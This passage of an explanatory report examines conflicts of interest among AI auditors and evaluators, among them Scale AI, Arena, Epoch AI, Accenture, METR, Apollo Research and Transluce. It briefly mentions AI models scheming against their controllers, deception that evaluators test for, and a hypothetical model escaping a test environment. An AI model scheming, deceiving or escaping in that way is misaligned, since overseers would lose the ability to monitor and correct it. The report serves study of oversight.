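Auditors in New York have a motive to be lenient because their clients can replace them. One auditor passed tools even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published report in which it had failed a client. The auditor may have been lenient, or clients that failed may not have published their reports. Nobody has repeated the audits with the same data, as engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat, so it is unclear how much payment distorts the results.

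If the city had assigned and paid every auditor in 2023, the 18 employers in the Cornell sample that posted audits might have received stricter ones. But any of the other 373 that used a tool and believed the law didn't cover it would still have had no auditor.

| Problem | Would a city-assigned, city-paid auditor solve it? | More direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Employer decides that its tool is not covered | No | Cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants |
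| Employer buys an audit and doesn't post it | Only if the auditor also reports to the city | Require auditors to file reports with the city |
| Developer withholds data | No | Give developers a legal duty to share it |
| Auditor chooses flattering data | Probably, if someone rechecks the work | Specify which data to use |
| Employer keeps using a tool with a low ratio | No | Set a minimum ratio |

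Wright and colleagues consider the first remedy the most important. They also suggest a minimum ratio, though they admit that any number would be arbitrary. The law's narrow scope also makes the payment problem worse, because an auditor that insists a tool is covered may lose the job to one that disagrees.

### Did a weak first law still help?

One auditor called Local Law 144 the "first pancake", which always turns out badly but has to come before the better ones. Wright and colleagues think the law's most likely benefit is making employers stop and measure what their tools do. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that this was happening, and that staff at client companies had begun to ask how their employer used AI. But these auditors were describing the benefits of their own services, and nobody has measured whether their clients' hiring became fairer.

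The law did lead some employers to give up the tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found employers avoiding them even without enforcement, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it no longer used them for jobs in New York. Giving up the tools reduces bias from software, but the human recruiters who replace them may be either more or less biased than the tools.

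Auditors' methods show little sign of improvement so far. By definition an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, but 54 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained at least one that did, usually because auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison. Almost all the employers with reports for both 2023 and 2024 kept the same auditor and the same type of data, and some of the second reports appeared to cover the same period as the first. Certifying auditors may not help much. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, warn that competing organisations could attract trainees by making their certificates cheaper and quicker to earn, and want governments to set minimum requirements.

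Outside researchers have gained more, because they can now examine published results. HireVue once shared its audit only under a non-disclosure agreement, but ratios for its tools now appear on its customers' websites. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that four of these customers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, seemed to have posted results from the same analyses.

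## Scale AI, Arena and Epoch AI: testers with developers as owners, customers or funders

New York's law at least bars an auditor from having a financial stake in the employer or the hiring tool. No similar rule prevented Meta from buying 49 per cent of Scale AI in June 2025, four months after the US government chose Scale to test AI models for it. Developers also have ties to other well-known testers. Arena, which runs a popular public ranking of models, sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, wrote a difficult mathematics test that OpenAI paid for and largely owns.

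### What the government agreed with Scale

Scale became known for supplying developers with labelled text and images for training their models. It also builds tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions it created with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a small unit of the Commerce Department, made Scale the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*.

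Scale AI and the institute planned to write tests together, in subjects that might include mathematics, reasoning and coding. A developer of any size could then have Scale AI test its model once and share the results with government institutes around the world. Scale AI presented this as a saving for governments, which would otherwise have to build testing facilities that were unlikely to keep up with demand. But the developer decided whether to have its model tested and whether to share the results with the institute.

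The agreement was a CRADA, a contract for joint research between a federal agency and a private partner. By law, the agency can contribute staff and facilities but cannot pay the partner. Scale therefore had to earn money elsewhere, and its biggest customers were the developers whose models it might test. ISS was in a similar position when it judged companies that bought its consulting.

### Meta's purchase and its rivals' response

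Meta paid $14.3 billion for a non-voting stake in Scale. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reports that the deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion and took its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to Meta. Wang is now both Scale's chair and Meta's chief AI officer, according to Estrada's *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel* (2026). His two roles and Meta's financial interest in Scale give Scale a reason to be lenient with Meta's models and harsh on those of competitors, though there is no evidence that it has been either.

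Meta's rivals worried more about what Meta might learn through Scale, because a company that supplies training data can see what its customers are trying to improve. Verdict cites a Reuters report that developers feared exposing their plans. Google had planned to spend $200 million with Scale in 2025 but began talking to other suppliers, and Microsoft also considered leaving, according to heise online's *After Meta entry*.

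Just after the deal, OpenAI's finance chief indicated that the company would keep working with Scale. Days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing the work out. It said it had started doing so before Meta's purchase because it needed more specialised data (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). Scale may still have some business from these customers. In December 2026 it cut dozens of jobs from a data team whose clients include OpenAI and Google, according to Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*.

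An evaluator can learn at least as much about a developer as a data supplier can. It may see what an unreleased model can do and where it fails weeks before competitors do. A developer might therefore refuse to let Scale test a new model even if it trusted Scale to score the model fairly.

Governments kept signing agreements with Scale. Scale AI (2025) announced a partnership with South Korea's AI Safety Institute in October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reports that the Pentagon awarded Scale a $100 million deal in September 2025 and a $500 million one in May 2026. The Pentagon wants help sorting data and making decisions, so Meta's stake matters less there than in testing. Governments also have no model designs that could leak to Meta. But an institute that tests through Scale needs developers to give Scale access, so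 rival developers' distrust of Scale is a problem for the institute too.

Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, reports that Scale's AI applications business is on course to overtake its data business within 18 months. A government that relies on Scale for tests therefore depends on a company increasingly focused on other work.

### What became of the agreement

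In early June 2025, days before Meta's purchase, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI later renegotiated its testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. There is no public record that CAISI reviewed the Scale agreement because of Meta's stake, or that any developer has sent it results from Scale's tests.

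The agreement's first benchmark came out in October 2026, twenty months after the two sides signed. By then the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The benchmark, DualChem, consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale ran about 30 advanced models on it. They typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67 per cent. The models usually answered questions even when they recognised them as potentially dangerous.

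The government chose chemistry as the subject of DualChem. Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, writes that federal experts also informed the scope and the categories of questions. This makes it harder for Scale to pick a topic that suits Meta, but Scale still ran the models and reported the scores. Scale withholds the test data so that developers cannot train on it. Yet Scale also sells training data to developers, and its chair runs Meta's AI work, so outsiders have to trust Scale not to share the questions with developers.

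### Should the government do its own testing?

In May 2026, Scale AI argued in *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* that the US government relied too heavily on developers to disclose the risks of their own models. Scale proposed that federal agencies specify which dangers to measure and commission outside evaluators to build and run the tests. The agencies would interpret the findings and warn whoever needed to prepare. Developers would provide early access to their models under formal agreements, and evaluators would assess new Chinese models within days of release. Scale thought all this could start immediately, without new laws or agencies.

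Scale's proposal improves on the 2025 arrangement because findings would go to the government and not just to developers that chose to share them. But Scale would be an obvious candidate for the work, and the proposal doesn't limit who may own an evaluator or mention Meta's stake.

CAISI can also test models itself. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow tests before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a separate platform that grades models on exclusive data, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).

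Developers don't own shares in government testers, but these testers answer to political superiors. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. One director lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. Some people hope closer ties to the president will bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear officials will soften their findings to please the industry.

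The centre also gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and a fiftieth of the value of Scale's latest Pentagon contract. Outside testers could add capacity, but they would do little for openness unless their contracts gave them the right to publish what the centre currently keeps to itself. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

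### Arena's ranking and its paying customers

Arena depends on the public's votes instead of a government contract. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena converts the votes into scores that work much like chess ratings:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

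A model with a 20-point lead should win about 53 per cent of votes, and one with a 100-point lead about 64 per cent. Small differences at the top of the table matter commercially, because developers advertise their rank when they release a model.

The Arena project became a company in 2025, with money from investors including Andreessen Horowitz, which also holds shares in OpenAI. It started selling evaluations to developers that September, and by December its sales were running at about $30 million a year. Arena says nobody can buy a better place in its public ranking, but some of the developers it ranks are now customers who could take their business away if they disliked their rankings.

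The best-documented problems with the ranking date from before those sales began. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few developers could privately test several versions of a model and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even when every version is equally good. If chance gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, chance alone put their scores 17 points apart.

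Developers also got very different amounts of data from Arena. Google received an estimated 19.2 per cent and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while the developers of 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7 per cent. Arena showed some companies' models to visitors more often and removed open-weight models more readily. The data are valuable because they show what Arena's visitors ask and which answers they like.

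To measure that value, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a small model on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions similar to those on the site. With no Arena data, the model beat a comparison model 23.5 per cent of the time. With 70 per cent Arena data, it won 49.9 per cent of the time, a relative gain of 112 per cent. The extra data made the model better at pleasing Arena's visitors, but did not improve its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

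Arena replied that it had been open about private testing, that every developer could submit models, and that submitting more of them than others did was not unfair. It also disputed some of the calculations. Arena is right that the lucky part of a released model's score fades once the model collects enough new votes. But a developer that has tried 27 versions may also have found the one whose style voters really prefer, and that advantage lasts.

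Meta's launch of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 shows how misleading this can be. Meta advertised the model's second place on Arena, but the version ranked there was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the one Meta released. When Arena added the released version, it came 32nd. Arena published a sample of the votes, said that Meta had not followed its policy as Arena expected, and revised its rules. After Singh and colleagues published their study, Arena also agreed to work on a fairer way of choosing which models to show, but it rejected their call to publish the scores of unreleased versions.

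Several of the researchers, including Singh, worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, so they had an interest in the dispute too. Their findings do not show that Arena sold favours, since it was not yet selling evaluations. As a research project, Arena already had a reason to accommodate developers because it wanted their newest models on its site, and paid evaluation gives it another reason.

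### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

A test with secret questions and definite answers avoids some of Arena's problems, because a charming style doesn't raise a model's score. Epoch AI released such a test, FrontierMath, in November 2024, with original problems from more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them. Earlier models had solved no more than 2 per cent. Epoch revised its paper that day to disclose that OpenAI had supported the work.

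Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. Some mathematicians might have refused to help a developer, or asked for different terms, if they had known.

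OpenAI had also received most of the problems and their solutions. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on them. But a developer can gain from a test without training on it, for example by trying several versions of a model on the problems and releasing the one that does best. Google and Anthropic didn't have the problems, so they couldn't do the same.

Under the terms Epoch published in January 2025, OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned, but Epoch withholds the solutions to about 50. This holdout set is Epoch's main safeguard. If a model had been tuned to the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, it should do noticeably worse on the holdout set.

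The results so far suggest that OpenAI did not tune its models to the problems it had. Epoch later added a harder group of problems, Tier 4, and again withheld some solutions. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 held-out Tier 4 problems but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI had in full. The samples are small, and the held-out problems may have been easier, but tuning to the known problems would normally produce the opposite pattern.

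Epoch has also published results unfavourable to OpenAI. When it tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10 per cent of the problems, far below OpenAI's earlier figure. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a different version of the model or a different selection of problems, so the gap does not prove that the first figure was wrong. But Epoch's decision to publish the result is evidence against the idea that OpenAI's funding stops it from reporting such findings.

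The holdout set was therefore a better safeguard than the contract. It lets Epoch check for one kind of unfair advantage whatever OpenAI intends, while the verbal promise worked only if OpenAI kept its word. The nonprofit evaluator METR avoids part of the problem by refusing payment from developers for its evaluations. But difficult tests are expensive to write, and if no government or independent donor pays for them, a developer may be the only buyer.

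### When a developer buys the testing tool

Some developers buy companies that make testing tools outright. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software helps companies find weaknesses in AI applications before releasing them. Promptfoo had 23 employees, but more than 130,000 software developers used its tools each month, as did teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents at companies, where it would also help customers document their tests for compliance.

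Companies that use Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with its rivals' models will now use a tool that OpenAI owns. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo promise that the software will remain open source and keep supporting other developers' models. Open-source code is a substantial protection because outsiders can inspect it for bias, and anyone can continue an independent version if OpenAI neglects it. But it does not protect customers who come to rely on the version inside Frontier. In *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo*, OpenAI (2026) told users in June that it was closing its own evaluation product and recommended Promptfoo instead.

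A regulator that watched only for developers buying whole companies would miss two deals involving other testers. In August 2025 Anthropic hired the founders and most of the staff of Humanloop, a maker of evaluation tools, without buying the company. In January 2026 Accenture, which works for developers, agreed to buy Faculty, a British firm that had tested models.

### What a contract could require

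A government that commissions tests could use the contract to prepare for a change in the tester's ownership. American procurement rules generally require the government's consent when a contract passes to a different company, but not when somebody buys shares in the contractor. A standard "change of control" clause might not have covered Meta's purchase either, because Meta bought less than half of Scale and got no voting rights.

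A better clause would require the evaluator to notify the agency before a developer closes a deal for even a small stake in it, perhaps 5 per cent, so that the agency can stop sending it confidential material. The clause would also require notice when a director or senior executive of the evaluator takes a job with a developer. The contract should also let the evaluator name its funders at any time, which Epoch could not do in 2024.

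The agency then needs a right to end the contract without penalty, which it would struggle to use if the vendor kept the tests. So the agency should hold its own copy of the questions, answers, software and past results, with permission to pass them to a new supplier. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, which could help an agency find that supplier.

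Even if a public agency holds the tests, the old vendor's staff may still remember the questions. If a developer buys the vendor, the agency should assume that the developer may know the questions and stop using them to judge that developer's models. To prepare, the agency could pay a second supplier to write a reserve set that the first never sees. Before retiring the old questions, it could run both sets on the same few models to keep the results comparable.

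## Accenture's paid evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company. Accenture also makes money by deploying Anthropic's Claude models at other businesses. A rule about developers buying shares in their testers would not cover this tie, because the tie comes from products the two companies sell together.

### From an essay to an agreement

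On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside teams with continuing, employee-like access to a developer. They would check that the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. There is a precedent in banking, where some supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. In later steps, developers and then governments would agree limits on the pace of progress, and these agreements would be of little use if nobody could verify them.

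Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. It already published hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both responded favourably. Karpf questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow.

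Six days after the essay, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead a team of embedded evaluators. Their work includes attacking models to expose weaknesses (red-teaming), testing safeguards, and assessing whether models behave as their developer intends (alignment). The announcement describes checking whether Anthropic keeps its promises as something embedded evaluators can do, but does not list it among Accenture's tasks.

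Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. This investment is not Accenture's fee, and some of Anthropic's share could go to other evaluators. But Anthropic's share alone would average at least $200 million a year, and $200 million is twenty times the budget of the US government's testing centre. The arrangement is not exclusive. Anthropic has also given a METR team employee-like access and was in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

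Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, when announcing the arrangement, the company said the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither source existed yet. Anthropic also acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

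### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A developer monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a committee of independent directors oversees the whole system.

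The accord sets a lower standard than Amodei had proposed. A developer could meet the third layer with an auditor who visits once a year and never gets the access an employee has. The accord is also voluntary. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

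In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would include both audits and embedded evaluators. Such a law would give evaluators a regulatory licence, and firms that had already built large teams would be well placed to benefit. Investors may have anticipated this. Accenture's shares rose 7 per cent in after-hours trading on the day of its announcement, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle (*Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation*, 2026).

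### What Accenture and Anthropic sell together

The two companies had worked together since at least March 2024, when Accenture (2024) announced a collaboration with Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. At the time, Anthropic said that more than 1,400 Accenture engineers would train as specialists in its models.

The partnership became much larger in December 2025, when Accenture agreed to train about 30,000 staff on Claude and set up the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with its own teams and sales strategy. Accenture also planned to give tens of thousands of its developers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what Anthropic called its largest deployment. The companies launched a joint product to help businesses adopt Claude Code and agreed to invest together in a centre for designing new services. They are targeting regulated industries and the public sector, so a government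 agency could buy Claude through the firm that evaluates it.

Fudzilla's *Anthropic leans on Accenture to flog AI to cautious corporates* (2025) reports that the deal runs for three years and makes Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest business customers. The deal would therefore come up for renewal around the end of 2028, when the five-year evaluation programme would still have almost three years left.

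Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). The OpenAI deal makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but its evaluators may see Anthropic's unreleased models while colleagues elsewhere in the firm are helping OpenAI win customers. Accenture would need to keep the two groups apart. Scale AI's clients had a similar worry after Meta's purchase.

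Replacing Accenture with another large professional firm might not remove the conflict of interest. KPMG and PwC, two "Big Four" accounting firms that could plausibly audit AI, both made deals with Anthropic in May 2026. KPMG is building Claude into the platform its 276,000 staff use to serve clients, and became Anthropic's preferred consulting partner for private equity. *Big Four consulting has 2 AI nightmares* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that KPMG also works with Microsoft and Google. PwC is using Claude to build technology and carry out deals for its clients, according to Anthropic's *PwC is deploying Claude to build technology* (2026). Deloitte, another Big Four firm, announced a large Claude rollout in October 2025. If a law barred auditors from doing other business with the developer they examine, Anthropic might have few large firms to choose from.

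### Faculty's change of owner

Faculty, a London company, began working in 2023 with the British taskforce that became the AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI named Faculty among the outside organisations that red-teamed its o1 model in 2024. Accenture agreed to buy Faculty in January 2026, a month after expanding its partnership with Anthropic. Accenture planned to make Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, its own chief technology officer.

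Faculty's specialists now work for Accenture, which has a business group devoted to selling Claude projects. If AISI hired Faculty to test Claude today, it would have to manage a conflict of interest that it did nothing to create.

### What financial auditors may not sell

American law has dealt for decades with the other services auditors sell. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed the following year, critics argued that Andersen had audited the accounts leniently to protect this income.

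The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars a listed company's auditor from selling it bookkeeping, financial computer systems, valuations, internal auditing and several other services. An auditor can still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee, which consists of independent directors, approves it in advance. The SEC, which enforces the ban, reasons that auditors should not check their own work, make management's decisions or argue a client's case.

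Researchers disagree about how much these services had damaged audits. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found that companies buying more of these services were more likely to just meet or narrowly beat profit forecasts, and made larger discretionary adjustments to their accounts. Both can be signs of manipulation. But Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) allowed better for companies' financial performance and found little evidence of lost independence. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied companies in financial distress and found that auditors who earned more from other services were no less willing to warn that such a client might fail.

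*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) looked at companies that later had to correct their accounts. It found no significant link between corrections and fees for financial systems or internal auditing, two of the services that Congress had banned. It did find some link between corrections and fees for a miscellaneous category of services. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax advice had fewer corrections, possibly because the auditors learned more about the business through the tax work.

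All four studies used data from before the ban. The ban's effect is hard to measure because the same Act also created a public board to inspect auditors and made chief executives certify their companies' accounts. The evidence for the ban is therefore weaker than the ban's reputation suggests, though studies of average fees could easily miss a few disastrous cases like Enron.

### The auditors' rules applied to Accenture

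Congress's list of services that auditors may not sell to their clients would hardly affect Accenture, which mostly buys from Anthropic and sells Claude projects to others. A separate SEC rule is more relevant because it bars auditors from doing business jointly with a company they audit, though they can buy its products as ordinary customers.

Ernst & Young broke this rule in the 1990s while auditing the software company PeopleSoft. The firm's consultants installed PeopleSoft's software for other businesses, and the two companies promoted that work together. In 2004 an SEC judge barred Ernst & Young from accepting new publicly listed audit clients for six months. The case did not depend on any error in PeopleSoft's accounts.

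These rules don't bind Accenture here, because it is evaluating Anthropic's models, not its accounts. But Accenture's ties to Anthropic look a lot like Ernst & Young's ties to PeopleSoft.

| Rule for American financial auditors | Accenture's position at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| No joint business with the client | They have a joint product, a dedicated business group and a shared investment |
| Ordinary purchases from the client are allowed | Using Claude Code would probably be acceptable, despite the scale |
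| No checking of their own work | A problem would arise if Accenture designed safeguards for Anthropic and then tested them |
| Independent directors choose the auditor and approve its other services | The White House accord calls for a board committee that oversees external evaluators, but it is voluntary |
| The lead audit partner must change after five years | The planned investment lasts five years, and embedded evaluation has no rotation standard |
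| A public board inspects the auditor's work | Evaluators have no agreed standards against which anyone could inspect them |

The joint business also limits what pooled funding could achieve. Suppose, with invented figures, that Accenture makes $20 million a year from evaluating Anthropic and $80 million from its Claude business. If a fund paid for the evaluations and assigned the evaluators, Anthropic could no longer threaten the $20 million. But it could still threaten the $80 million by favouring another consultancy when the commercial partnership came up for renewal. Pooled funding, Anthropic's preferred reform, would therefore leave most of the conflict in place unless the fund also refused to assign evaluators who do business with the developer.

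### The case for a large consultancy

Anthropic had practical reasons to turn to a firm like Accenture. Embedded evaluators may see unreleased models and commercial secrets, and a large consultancy has long experience keeping clients' information secure. It can also recruit and train people faster than a small nonprofit, which matters while specialists are scarce. But Accenture's total headcount is a poor measure of its ability to test dangerous models. Faculty had only about 400 people when Accenture agreed to buy it, and not all of them tested models.

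Accenture knows how businesses use AI day to day, and Anthropic wants it to apply that knowledge to the evaluations. Accenture's evaluators may notice ordinary failures that specialists in catastrophic risk overlook, much as auditors who also sold tax advice may have learned things that improved their audits.

A large firm also has more to lose from a scandal, which corresponds to a high penalty for leniency, *P*, in the earlier inequality. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so Anthropic's expected $200 million a year would be less than 0.3 per cent of it. But Enron's fees were also only about half a per cent of Arthur Andersen's worldwide revenue, and Andersen still failed to stop the fraud. The partners who handled Enron depended far more on the account than the firm as a whole did. The staff of Accenture's Anthropic business group might be in a similar position, so it matters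 whether they have any say over the evaluators' pay or promotion.

Accenture's own dependence on Claude could help or hinder its work as an evaluator. If Claude Code introduced security flaws into the systems of Accenture's clients, Accenture would suffer, so it has good reason to find them early. It has less reason to publicise them, since alarming its clients could hurt sales. Its interests therefore favour reporting flaws more frankly in private than in public.

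It is true that no other funding existed, but Anthropic was prepared to spend far more than Koivula and Tlaie had suggested each developer pay into a shared fund. It could have put some of that money into an irrevocable trust and let independent trustees choose the evaluators, even if no other developer joined. Setting up a trust would have taken longer than six days, and Anthropic might reasonably have wanted evaluators in place in the meantime.

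### How to judge the arrangement

By early December 2026, Accenture had not published any findings from inside Anthropic. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, but the update he linked to was about METR. It is too early to draw conclusions from the lack of published findings, since an evaluator needs time to learn how a company works.

METR, which Anthropic does not pay, could provide something like Gujarat's back-checks. Anthropic could give METR and Accenture the same access to the same model and ask each to write up its conclusions before seeing the other's. If Accenture repeatedly missed or played down serious problems that METR reported, that would be evidence of bias or lack of skill. Comparing their evidence in detail could help show which, because a biased evaluator may have the damaging results in its files and leave them out of its summary.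 Agreement would be reassuring, but both teams could still miss the same problems.

Outsiders would also learn from the contract whether Anthropic can end the work without giving a reason, who approves the text of a report, and whether Accenture can tell a regulator about a danger that Anthropic prefers to keep private. The companies could disclose these terms without exposing technical secrets.

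Incidents would be a harder test. If Anthropic discloses that a model has escaped from a test environment, for example, investigators could check whether Accenture's team knew, and when and with whom it raised the matter. Reports from the months before the commercial deal expires at the end of 2028 would deserve particular attention, because an unwelcome finding could hurt Accenture most then.

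## METR, Apollo Research and other specialist evaluators: who grants access and who may publish

Anthropic pays Accenture but not METR, a nonprofit evaluator that also has staff inside the company. METR refuses fees, which removes the most obvious reason to be lenient. But it still needs Anthropic's permission to see unreleased models and internal records, and Anthropic can remove evidence from what METR publishes. OpenAI has similar power over METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which agreed in November 2026 to assess its models from inside the company.

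### Money and products

METR became a separate nonprofit in 2023. It measures what AI agents can do on their own and examines whether developers could keep them under control. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised about $71 million in commitments, roughly seven times the annual budget of the US government's testing centre. Even if METR accepted fees, a single developer could not bankrupt it by withdrawing one.

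Transluce is also a nonprofit and makes Docent, software for analysing how AI agents behave. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither the organisation nor its staff will accept payment for the pilot. OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and desks.

Apollo Research specialises in "scheming", in which a model secretly works against the people who control it. At the end of 2024, it was still seeking donors who would commit seven-figure sums every year, and fundraising took up much of its leaders' time (Apollo Research, 2024). It now also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. At OpenAI, Apollo will judge whether anyone would detect a scheming model. If it concludes that OpenAI's safeguards would miss one, other companies might decide they need something like Watcher. Apollo could therefore gain from a harsh finding, as ISS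 could when it sold advice to companies it had criticised, though nobody has shown that Watcher influences Apollo's work.

Goodfire is an investor-backed company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, invested in it in April 2025. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings and will use them to make models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may be valuable, but a regulator would do well to treat Goodfire as closer to a supplier than to an independent examiner.

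### What the agreements allow

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, it shows the confidential material to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic has no veto over those conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including Accenture and SecureBio, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

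Sam Altman of OpenAI had also promised "employee-like access" in September, but the agreements his company signed in November are narrower.

| Agreement | What the evaluators examine | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices, with continuing, employee-like access for six staff | Their own conclusions; Anthropic can redact non-public information |
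| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and probably OpenAI's monitoring | Their own findings, subject to redaction and requests for delay |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control and whether anyone would detect it; six staff for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
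| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, over six weeks | A report on released models only; OpenAI can redact non-public information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Selected findings as the work progresses |

Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about that model. Suppose it found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but missed serious deception in the internal one. Its public report could include only the first finding, although Transluce could add that OpenAI's restrictions had affected its conclusions. The full report would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety work. That is a real safeguard, but it relies on the committee to act on findings the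 public cannot see.

Apollo faces a different restriction. If an OpenAI engineer mentions a problem in conversation, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing one employee's mistake as fact, but it also lets OpenAI withhold facts that its employees know but have not recorded.

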